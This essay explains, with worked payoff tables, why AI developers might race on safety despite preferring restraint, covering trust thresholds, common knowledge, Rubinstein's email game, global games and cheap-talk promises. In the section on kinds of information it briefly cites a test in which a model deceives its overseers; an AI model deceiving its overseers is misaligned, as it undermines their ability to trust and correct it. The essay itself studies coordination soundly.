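# Information-sharing and common knowledge in cooperation on safety among AI developers

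## Why might AI developers race even if none of them wants to?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power. They also work on safety by testing models before release, studying how models might fail or how people might misuse them, and sometimes holding a model back. This work takes time and money, so a company that does less of it can usually move faster. Developers cooperate on safety when they all keep up some acceptable level of this work, each on the understanding that the others will too, while remaining free to compete over everything else.

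Many people inside these companies say that they want the whole field to move more carefully, but that competition prevents any one company from doing so alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In September, Anthropic's head, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and that developers must slow the improvement of their models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Days later, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin)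 pointed to competing incentives that could still make a slowdown unlikely.

Rival AI developers race even though they say they would prefer restraint. Some may be insincere, but sincere companies could still end up racing, and simple game theory shows how.

### The race to the bottom on safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, gave the standard statement of the problem for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies ordinarily have reason to make safe products because customers pay less for dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators set rules. The paper argues that all of these incentives work less well for AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and often the company can't either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of a technology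 that changes quickly.

Competition then makes things worse. Suppose that coming first is worth more than coming second, and one company trims its safety work to gain speed. Its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to trim too. Once all of them have done it, they stand roughly where they would have stood anyway, except that every one of them is now building a riskier system. In the extreme case, Askell and colleagues note, the companies cut so much that winning is barely worth it to the winner. (Drug companies also gain from being early to market. The likeliest reason they have not raced to the bottom in the same way, on this account, is that regulation and liability have raised the bottom.)

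This is a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect, which here means failing to keep up the acceptable level of safety work. Askell and colleagues adapted this definition from the philosopher Jon Elster, who required that each party do better by defecting regardless of what the others do. They replaced that condition with "given what we expect others will do". The change matters because it allows a company's choice to depend on what it believes about its rivals, which Elster's version rules out. A wrong belief about the rivals could then be the entire problem, in which case information could solve it.

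### The payoff table and the trust threshold

Suppose two developers can each cooperate or defect. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's may be different.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer cooperates** | a | b |
| **Developer defects** | c | d |

Let p be the probability that the developer assigns to its rival's cooperating. Askell and colleagues assume that it is rational to cooperate when the expected payoff of doing so is the larger one:

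p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The following payoffs are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones: mutual cooperation is worth a = 10, cooperating alone b = 0, defecting alone c = 8, and mutual defection d = 4. If the rival cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields an expected 10p, and defecting yields 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4p + 4. Cooperating is the better choice when p is above 2/3, a figure called the trust threshold. A developer that puts p at 60% will race, even though it would much prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and its rival may have the same payoffs and the same estimate.

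If mutual defection becomes less attractive, with d = 1 instead of 4, defecting yields 7p + 1 and the threshold drops to 1/3. The same developer, still 60% confident that its rival will cooperate, now cooperates too.

If d is 4 again but the prize for defecting alone rises to c = 12, cooperation would require 10p > 8p + 4, so p would have to exceed 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a developer certain that its rival will cooperate would defect, because it does best by defecting alone.

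With c = 12, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. With c = 8, it is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. This game is also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable in an assurance game.

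In an assurance game (where a is above c, and d above b) the threshold has a simple formula:

p > (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)]

The numerator is what a developer loses by being the only careful one, and a − c is what it gains by matching a careful rival instead of exploiting it. As a − c shrinks towards zero, the threshold rises towards 1. If a − c becomes negative, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

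More trust does not always make developers more careful. Suppose that mutual recklessness is so ruinous that a developer would rather be the only careful one, but that it still gains by being reckless when its rival is careful: a = 10, b = 5, c = 12, d = 0. Under the rule, the developer should now cooperate only if p is below 5/7, so reassuring it that its rival is careful can lead it to be reckless. Askell and colleagues set such "anti-coordination" games aside in their footnotes, but they matter for any plan to ease a race by reassuring developers about their rivals.

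### Which game is it?

Most of the argument over this question is about states, but its structure also applies to developers. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a table of payoffs to represent the view of those who favour racing to artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain). Each side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race, and 0 if it is left behind, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that a race raises the risk of catastrophe and that winning may not bring domination over the losers. In their revised table, mutual racing is worth 1 and racing alone is worth 3, the same as mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

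With the revised payoffs (a = c = 3, b = 0 and d = 1), racing is still the better choice at every level of trust short of certainty, and at certainty the two options tie. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to attend to the order of the payoffs rather than the exact figures, but any payoffs in this order give the same result. Their argument needs racing alone to be somewhat worse than mutual restraint. If racing alone is worth 2 instead of 3, for example, restraint is the better choice once trust exceeds 1/2. Given the catastrophic risks they list, they may well be right that racing alone is worse, in which case the developers are in an assurance game.

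Whether the players race or pause depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They vary how much harm the states expect from losing control of such a system. When the expected harm is low, both states race. When it is high enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. At levels in between, both prefer a mutual pause but each fears being the only one to pause, as in the assurance game. There are also conditions under which the state that is ahead would pause and the one behind would race to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues stress that the perceived harm determines the outcome, since states act on what they believe.

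In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar middle range of risk for companies, in which racing and pacing are both equilibria. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Companies also interact repeatedly, so one that defects can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues point out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may therefore have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. However, they add that if AI progress becomes very rapid, the race may resemble a single round.

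These arguments make it a serious possibility that frontier developers are in an assurance game, though they don't prove it. Whether they are matters to anyone who hopes to slow a race with information, because in a one-off prisoner's dilemma a developer does better by racing even if it learns that its rival will hold back.

### Five factors, and what information can do to them

Askell and colleagues use the rule to identify five factors that favour cooperation, one for each letter in the rule. The examples in the table below come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for general readers. In the last column, one payoff in the assurance game above (10, 0, 8, 4; threshold 2/3) changes by two points in the direction that favours cooperation.

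| Factor | Change | Example | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies publicly commit to a high standard of safety | 2/3, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | a rises | Fraud and risk staff from different firms meet to improve their methods | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | b rises | EU rules require lead-free solder, so a rival's violation costs a compliant firm little | 1/2 |
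| Low advantage | c falls | A maker that departs from the USB standard gets a plug that fits almost nothing | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | d falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants | 1/2 |

The solder and USB plug examples illustrate payoffs well but show little about persuasion, because a law or a technical fact made defection unprofitable and nobody had to learn about anyone else's intentions. The nuclear example is closer to a case of information changing behaviour, though a reactor accident was needed to supply that information.

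Still, information can make a difference in every row, because a developer acts on the p it estimates and the payoffs it expects. Fining defectors or rewarding careful developers changes the actual payoffs, but where a developer's beliefs are wrong, correcting them may be enough. Changing its beliefs about the rival may move its estimate of p past the threshold, while changing its beliefs about the payoffs moves the threshold itself.

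Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs, joint research, more openness to outside scrutiny, and incentives for keeping to high standards. The misconceptions they name are that safety and security risks can be ignored, that only relative gains matter, and that the parties' interests conflict more than they really do. They also warn that hostile talk about an AI race can help cause one. In their view, common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for getting cooperation started. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for ways to coordinate.

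The paper argues for this claim but does not test it. It contains no experiment and no data on whether companies behaved differently after learning of one another's worries. Askell and colleagues call their analysis the beginning of a program of research.

### Four kinds of information

"Information" covers several things here, and they enter the rule in different places.

Information about risks, such as a test in which a model deceives its overseers or an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, changes the payoffs, but its effect on cooperation depends on whose haste causes the danger. In the example above, the danger arose only when both companies rushed, so d fell from 4 to 1 and the threshold halved. If one reckless company is enough to cause a disaster that hits everyone, b falls along with d, because a careful company with a reckless rival suffers too. Subtracting 3 from both puts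 the threshold back at 2/3. But the danger should also lower c, the payoff of being the reckless one, and subtracting 3 from b, c and d gives a threshold of 4/9. Warnings therefore work best when they persuade a developer that its own haste is dangerous, since believing only that its rival's haste is dangerous gives it little reason to slow down.

Learning how concerned a rival is gives a developer new information about the rival's payoffs, but not about the technology. A company that believes its rival has c = 12 should expect the rival to defect, and should defect too. If it learns that the rival is as worried as it is, with c = 8, it no longer has that reason to race. The rival still might not cooperate, because it has its own threshold to clear and may be just as mistaken about the first company.

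A developer can also announce what it intends to do or publish the rules it plans to follow. In 2018 OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Such an announcement directly affects p if rivals believe it. But a company with the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs would also want its rivals to believe it, so they have reason to doubt it.

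Finally, developers can share information about what they do and what their systems can do. Askell and colleagues suggest letting outside visitors into the lab and opening individual systems to detailed scrutiny. Evidence of careful conduct supports trust better than a statement of good intentions does. The effect of sharing evidence about capabilities is harder to predict, since news that a rival is close behind may increase the temptation to cut corners.

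### When there is no shared problem to solve

The whole analysis depends on the assumption that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. Late entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries they have done better than the pioneers. If the same is true of AI, speed is less valuable, so developers are under less pressure to cut safety.

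The choice between cooperating and defecting is also much cruder than the choices real companies face. Safety spending comes in degrees, and a company may underinvest because it failed to foresee the consequences, without deciding to defect. Its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping an agreement, particularly if the agreement is vague. Askell and colleagues list all of these as shortcomings of their model.

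The most doubtful assumption, though, is that the developers share a problem. Each must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (a greater than d), and a developer that thinks the risks are small may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game in which this preference depends on the risk of disaster. In each round, two unsafe players earn 2 apiece and two safe players earn 1, an ordering game theorists call Deadlock. A dilemma appears only after counting the chance of disaster over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the risk exceeds about 13%. A player who puts the risk at 30% expects about 48 from mutual unsafe play and would prefer the 59, but one who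 puts it at 5% expects about 65 and would rather both were unsafe.

Real developers could easily disagree that much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even those who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Disagreement can also be self-serving. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build their systems. That seems right, but a developer that thinks highly of its own methods may conclude from this that only its rivals' haste is dangerous.

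One unworried company can be enough to keep the others racing. Askell and colleagues describe a less cautious company that sees little harm in defecting. A more cautious company realises this, expects no reciprocation, and so has less reason to hold back itself. An honest exchange of views then makes matters worse, because the cautious company learns that its rival really isn't concerned and lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival will cooperate. Evidence about the risk itself might help if it is strong enough to persuade the developer that doubts it.

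## Why is public knowledge different from everyone knowing privately?

In an assurance game, a developer's choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to its rival cooperating. The rival's choice likewise depends on what it expects the developer to do, so to estimate p, the developer has to consider what its rival believes, including what the rival believes about the developer. Two companies can both know about a danger and want to hold back because of it, but still race because neither is sure what the other thinks.

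### Climbing the levels

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, separately discover that a popular safety test misses a dangerous kind of failure. Each would delay its next model if it expected the other to do the same. The flaw is mutual knowledge, meaning everyone knows about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, mutual knowledge by itself implies nothing about what anyone believes the others know. As far as Alder can tell, Birch has noticed nothing and will release its model on schedule.

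Now an auditor who works for both companies tells Alder in confidence that Birch has found the flaw, and tells Birch the same about Alder. Each company knows that the other knows. But Alder hasn't heard about the auditor's call to Birch, so for all it knows, Birch still thinks Alder doesn't know about the flaw. In that case, Birch would expect Alder to release on schedule and would do the same.

If the auditor then tells each company that it has also spoken to the other, Alder knows that Birch knows that Alder knows. This settles the earlier doubt but creates a similar one, because Alder can't tell whether Birch has heard about this latest call. Each further round of confidential calls adds one level of knowledge and leaves a doubt at the next. If the auditor had brought both companies into one room and described the flaw there, none of these doubts would have arisen, because the flaw would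 have been common knowledge, known at every level at once.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first explicit analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about how people settle on practices such as which side of the road to drive on. In his account, a fact is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs meets three conditions. Here the fact is that the test is flawed, and the state of affairs is the meeting. Everyone has reason to believe that the meeting took place, the meeting indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and it indicates to everyone that the test is flawed. Since those present can see one another, each has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe that the test is flawed. The same reasoning supports every higher level, without anyone having to work through the levels one at a time.

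In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) defined common knowledge by its levels: both people know a fact, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. He gave a similar illustration, in which two people see each other at an event. He proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of some probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. He also showed, with a small example, that knowing each other's estimates is not enough. The example follows, with a story about AI added.

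Four cases, numbered 1 to 4, are equally likely, and a planned model will cause a disaster in cases 1 and 4. Alder's tests show only whether the true case is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. Birch's tests show only whether it is case 4. The true case is 1, so Alder, left with cases 1 and 2, puts the risk at 1/2, and Birch, left with cases 1, 2 and 3, puts it at 1/3. Each knows how the other's tests work and can deduce the other's estimate, yet they disagree. Their estimates are not common knowledge, because Birch can't rule out case 3, and in case 3 Alder would not know whether Birch's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

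Suppose Birch now announces its estimate of 1/3, which Alder already knew. The announcement publicly rules out case 4. If the truth were case 3, Alder would now see that there was no danger and drop its estimate to 0. Alder instead repeats its estimate of 1/2, which Birch already knew, so Birch can rule out case 3 and raise its own estimate to 1/2. The companies reach agreement by telling each other only things they both already knew.

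Real disagreements about AI risk are harder to resolve. Aumann observed that people who respect one another's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic error. He also cited a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. Announcing an estimate makes it common knowledge only if the two sides trust each other to report honestly.

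### The electronic mail game

Companies rarely meet in one room and usually exchange messages instead. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that even many rounds of confirmation may not work as well as a meeting. His game also applies to Alder and Birch, with the payoffs used earlier for developers.

There is a 0.51 probability that there is no serious danger, in which case each company does best by racing, whatever the other does (a = 10, b = 0, c = 12, d = 4). There is a 0.49 probability that the danger is real, in which case the companies play the assurance game with a trust threshold of 2/3 (the same payoffs except c = 8). Only Alder learns which it is. If the danger is real, Alder's computer automatically emails Birch, Birch's computer replies with a confirmation, Alder's computer confirms that confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance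 of being lost, and if one is lost, the exchange ends. Each company then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides whether to cooperate or race.

1. If there is no danger, Alder sends nothing and races.
2. If Birch receives nothing, either there is no danger (probability 0.51) or Alder's email vanished (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). Birch is therefore 99% sure that there is no danger, and it races.
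3. If Alder has sent one email and heard nothing back, either the email vanished (0.01) or Birch's reply did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). It is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, that the email vanished, which would mean that Birch received nothing and is racing. Alder can put p at 49.75% at most. That is below 2/3, so Alder races.
4. If Birch has replied once and heard nothing further, either its reply vanished, and Alder is racing for the reason just given, or Alder's next email did. The odds are the same, so Birch races.

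The same argument applies to any number of messages. On average, the companies exchange about a hundred messages before one is lost. By then both know about the danger, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but neither will cooperate. However long the exchange was, each company thinks its own last message slightly more likely than not to have been lost.

Rubinstein thought the result paradoxical, since we intuitively expect people to act after enough confirmations. The result also depends on a threshold above 1/2. If the danger were grave enough to lower the threshold to 1/3, Alder's 49.75% would be enough for it to cooperate after a single unanswered email, provided it expected Birch to cooperate on receiving one. Both could still race if each expected the other to, but the unreliable channel would no longer rule out cooperation.

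### How much shared confidence is enough

Strict common knowledge is hard to achieve, because someone may always have missed the announcement. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) replaced certainty with a probability. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has at least probability p of being true, everyone thinks there is at least probability p that all the others believe this, and so on at every higher level. When p is high enough for the payoffs at stake, people can coordinate much as they would under common knowledge.

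A small change to the email game illustrates this. Suppose that, instead of Alder passing the news to Birch, a mediator who knows about the danger emails both companies and asks for no confirmation. Each message still has a 1% chance of vanishing, so a company that receives the email is 99% sure that the other has too. If both plan to cooperate on receiving it, each then puts p at 99%, well above 2/3, and has reason to follow the plan. This remains true until the chance of losing a message rises to one in three. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) analyses a mediator of this kind and also finds that the players can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, with the limit depending on the payoffs.

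In the mediator's version, two emails are enough to create common belief in the danger at the 99% level, meaning that both sides are at least 99% sure of the danger, at least 99% sure that they both are, and so on. Even a thousand emails can't raise that level above 49.75% in Rubinstein's version, because some message's sender always doubts that it arrived. Informing both sides in the same way therefore does more for cooperation than adding confirmations.

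Common p-belief also limits how far people can disagree. Monderer and Samet showed that when two people with the same priors have common p-belief of each other's estimates, the estimates can't differ by more than 2(1 − p). Neeman's *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1993) tightened the limit to 1 − p. If one developer puts the risk of disaster at 30% and another at 5%, and these estimates are common p-belief for some p above 75%, the developers must have started from different priors or be reasoning differently.

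### Why small doubts can favour racing

Doubts about the size of the danger can have the same effect as doubts about whether a message arrived in the email game. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called a choice risk-dominant if, roughly, a player who makes it loses less by guessing wrong about the other player. When both players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to race or cooperate. Racing is therefore risk-dominant when the trust threshold is above 1/2, and cooperating is risk-dominant when the threshold is below 1/2.

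Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme explained in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) why players might end up at the risk-dominant choice. In a global game, the payoffs depend on a quantity that each player estimates privately with a small error. Here, that quantity is x, the expected harm to a developer from its own haste. Mutual cooperation is worth 10 and cooperating alone 0, as before. Racing alone is worth 12 − x and mutual racing 8 − x, so the trust threshold is (8 − x)/6.

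| Danger (x) | Racing alone (c) | Both racing (d) | Trust threshold | What developers do on private estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 | None: racing is always better | Race |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2/3 | Race |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 1/3 | Cooperate |
| 9 | 3 | −1 | None: cooperating is always better | Cooperate |

A developer that estimates x at just under 2 races, since racing is better whatever its rival does. One whose estimate is just over 2 would cooperate only if it were almost certain that its rival would. But its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is about an even chance that the rival's estimate is below 2 and it will race. This developer therefore races too. The same reasoning applies to developers with successively higher estimates, up to x = 5, where a developer needs only a 1/2 chance that its rival will cooperate. Similarly, a developer that estimates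 x at just under 8 would cooperate even if its rival were very unlikely to, and there is about an even chance that the rival's estimate is above 8, so it cooperates. This reasoning extends down to x = 5. As the errors in the estimates shrink, the only remaining outcome is that developers with estimates below 5 race and those with estimates above 5 cooperate.

At x = 4, both developers may have estimated the danger almost perfectly. Each may be sure that they would do better if they both cooperated, and sure that the other is sure of this too. They still race, because a chain of small doubts connects their situation to one in which racing is simply the better choice. At x = 6, a similar chain leads them to cooperate.

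Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, who applied this theory to currency crises, also found that a public estimate of x makes both outcomes stable again if it is precise enough compared with the private ones. This makes cooperation possible at x = 4 and racing possible at x = 6, where private estimates alone would have ruled them out. The theory therefore does not guarantee that publicity helps, and the case for publicity is strongest when the threshold is high.

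Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the theory in the laboratory in 2004 and found a smaller difference between public and private information than it predicts. Their subjects behaved much the same in both cases, though they coordinated somewhat more often on the outcome that was better for everyone when the information was public.

### Butchers, bakers and a loudspeaker

The best-known test of whether people treat common knowledge differently from private knowledge is in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), by Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker. The researchers recruited 1,033 people for four experiments, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played online as a butcher or a baker. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit if the butcher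 made hot dogs. Making hot dogs was worthwhile only on days when the price was good. Each participant's pay depended on both partners' choices.

What varied was how the news of a good price reached the two partners:

- **Private knowledge:** a messenger told the participant and gave no indication of what the partner knew.
- **Secondary knowledge:** the participant also learned that the partner knew.
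- **Tertiary knowledge:** the participant learned, in addition, that the partner knew that the participant knew.
- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15% of people tried to cooperate with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that Pinker gave the figures in a lecture as about 10%, just under half and about 90%. In both sets of figures, people tried to cooperate far more often when they heard the news publicly, over a loudspeaker, than when they heard it from a messenger. Both kinds of shared knowledge led to cooperation rates of around half, so an extra level of "he knows that I know" seems to have raised cooperation much less than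 the loudspeaker did.

The experiment does not establish that people need common knowledge in the strict sense. A loudspeaker also makes a participant more confident that the partner will act, and if that confidence passes the trust threshold, common p-belief explains the result just as well. Commenters on the forum post *Contra Common Knowledge* propose replacing the stricter idea with something like common p-belief. The participants were also strangers with little at stake. Most importantly for AI, neither partner could gain by letting the other down. Thomas described coordination as a knowledge problem and altruism as a motivation problem.

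*You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2013) reported a less clear result from an earlier experiment with a different game. In a weak-link game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7, everyone's pay rises with the lowest number picked, and a higher number costs its chooser more. Everyone does best if all pick 7, but a player who is alone in picking 7 would have earned more with a lower number. The experimenters advised pairs of players to pick 7 and varied how much each knew about whether the other had received the advice. Advice helped even when players knew nothing about whether their partners had it. Contrary to what the researchers expected, players who knew only that their partners also had the advice sometimes coordinated more often than players for whom it was common knowledge. Publicity did not add the large extra effect it had for the butchers and bakers. One possible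 explanation is that players can already predict each other's likely choice from advice to pick a particular number, but not from a hot dog price.

### How a public event does the work

Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains many ceremonies as ways of creating common knowledge. At a coronation or a festival, each person sees what is happening and sees the rest of the crowd watching. Chwe points out that people often gather in circles facing inwards, where everyone can see that everyone else is paying attention. He applies the same idea to advertising. When Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl, viewers learned about the computer and knew that millions of others were learning about it too. This mattered to potential buyers because the computer would be more useful if many others also bought it.

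Everyone can see an event without it being public in this sense. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give the example of residents who each peer through a crack in the curtains and see an act of vandalism in the courtyard, but don't see one another watching. Similarly, many researchers at different companies could read the same alarming test result without seeing that the others had read it.

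De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people draw the right conclusions from public events. They gave 60 participants stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In some stories the two openly witnessed an event together, such as a car crash in front of their garden. Averaged over these public stories, participants were 87.7% confident that Edward knew about the event. Their confidence was 76.2% for a belief with two layers (in the crash story, "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash"), 74.1% for four layers and 72.5% for six. Confidence hardly fell between two layers and six, as one would expect if people infer the layers from the fact that the event was public instead of working them out one by one.

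Another 57 people watched cartoons in which two security guards saw someone spill coffee in a library. When the guards could see each other, 89.5% of viewers agreed that a belief with 18 nested layers was justified. When a bookcase hid the guards from each other, 17.5% still agreed, although nothing supported the belief. So people sometimes mistake private knowledge for common knowledge. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when designing the study, which the third caught. An executive who has spoken frankly to a counterpart at another company may also overestimate how much is common knowledge between them.

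### Concerns that most people hold and few express

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group hold a view but believe that most of the others do not. Suppose that five developers are all worried about the pace of AI, but all speak confidently in public because investors and customers expect it. Each knows that its own confidence is partly for show but assumes that the others' is sincere. Each therefore sets p too low, and its own public statements help mislead the others.

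The economist Timur Kuran studied a common cause of this error in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He called it preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. His main examples are political. *Now Out of Never* (1991) uses a simple model to show why revolutions surprise even their participants. In the model, each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they join.

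In a group of ten people, each person will join a protest once a certain share of the group is protesting. If their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%, only the first person protests, because 10% is not enough for anyone else. If one of the 20% thresholds drops to 10%, that person joins, which brings the share to 20% and draws in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. In the original group, both outside observers and the members themselves would have seen one dissenter and nine people who seemed contented.

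Silence is therefore poor evidence that people are unconcerned. It also sustains itself, because speaking first has drawbacks and the benefit depends on how many others follow. *The problem with common knowledge*, a review of Pinker's 2025 book on the subject, reports his suggestion that repressive regimes care less about suppressing what individuals privately know than about stopping it from becoming common knowledge. In some groups, private knowledge fails to become common knowledge even without censorship.

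### What a joint statement adds to private conversations

Private conversations can correct a mistaken belief about one rival, but they are a poor way to inform a whole industry. Even if every pair among five developers had a frank conversation, Alder would not know what Birch had heard from the other three, or what those three expected of Birch. *Faulty Communication*, which examines variations on Rubinstein's game, extends his result to more than two players who meet publicly but not as a full group. A statement that all five sign and publish together gives everyone the same information, as the mediator's emails did, and each signatory can see who else signed. Schulman hoped *Pacing the Frontier* would help create this kind of common knowledge.

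A joint statement can also overcome the reluctance to go first. Its organisers can collect signatures in confidence and publish only once they have enough. In Kuran's original group, nobody would join a lone protester, but nine of the ten would sign a letter that stayed secret until it had nine names.

How much becomes common knowledge depends on the wording. Lee and Pinker asked people about characters who made a bribe, a threat or a sexual advance either openly or by hints. As the Association for Psychological Science describes the results, when the speaker hinted, people became less certain about what the characters believed with each added layer of "she knows that he knows". When the speaker was blunt, their certainty stayed firm. If a joint statement says only that AI "carries risks", each signatory is left wondering what the others took it to mean. They would have much less doubt if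 it said that each would accept a six-month delay if the others did.

Even then, the public fact is that the companies signed, and they may not have meant it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* gives the example of a cook who tells a group of diners that at least one of them is messy. The announcement creates common knowledge only if the cook is telling the truth. Otherwise, it creates only common belief. Even sincere concern does not settle what the developers will do. In the assurance game with a threshold of 2/3, mutual racing is still stable when it is common knowledge that all the developers would prefer mutual restraint. They also need a shared expectation that restraint will happen, and a date or a specific action gives them something to expect.

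In a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of shared knowledge is enough to make developers hold back, because each does better by racing even against a rival that is certain to hold back. Making the payoffs common knowledge could also lead a developer to race if it had held back only because it mistook the situation for an assurance game. It would learn that both it and its rival do better by racing.

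## Can a promise without a penalty change what a rival does?

If a developer wants its rival to expect restraint, the obvious way is to promise it. Suppose Alder tells Birch that it will hold back its next model for six months of extra testing. No contract obliges Alder to wait, nobody will fine it for releasing early, and Birch can't check how the testing is going.

Economists call a statement like this cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing to make it and faces no penalty for breaking it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues, against some economists, that such statements can be believable and, against others, that talking doesn't always lead to the best available outcome. A speaker can have a reason to be honest because listeners act on what they hear, and their actions affect the speaker. Suppose a job applicant knows her own ability and the employer doesn't. If she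 would be unhappy in a job that didn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be good at it.

### Two tests for a promise

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement about what someone plans to do. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two colleagues want to eat together and one names a restaurant, her statement passes both tests. She will want to go there once he believes her, and she has no reason to name a restaurant she isn't going to.

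Using the earlier payoffs, Alder's promise is self-committing if a (mutual cooperation) is greater than c (racing alone). It is self-signalling only if c is no greater than d (mutual racing). If c is greater than d, a developer that plans to race also gains when its rival holds back.

In the prisoner's dilemma (a = 10, b = 0, c = 12, d = 4), the promise fails both tests. Alder would break it even if Birch believed it.

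In the assurance game, where c is 8, the promise is self-committing. If Alder thinks that Birch believes it, Alder expects Birch to hold back, and so prefers to hold back too and get 10 rather than race and get 8. But even if Alder has already decided to race, it would still like Birch to believe the promise, because it gets 8 if Birch holds back and only 4 if Birch races. Alder would therefore make the same promise whether it intended to hold back or to race.

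Aumann raised this objection in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), using a stag hunt with the same structure. He argued that if each player gains from the other's cooperation whether or not they cooperate themselves, an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000). The objection applies to most plausible versions of an AI race, because a company trying to come first nearly always has a better chance if its rivals slow down.

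The strength of the objection depends on how many companies would lie. Suppose Birch is 60% confident that Alder will hold back, but needs to be at least 2/3 confident to hold back itself. If every company that meant to race would promise restraint anyway, Alder's promise leaves Birch's confidence at 60%, and Birch races. If only half of them would lie, the promise raises Birch's confidence to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%, and Birch holds back. A moderate amount of honesty is enough in this example, but game theory alone can't establish whether companies are that honest.

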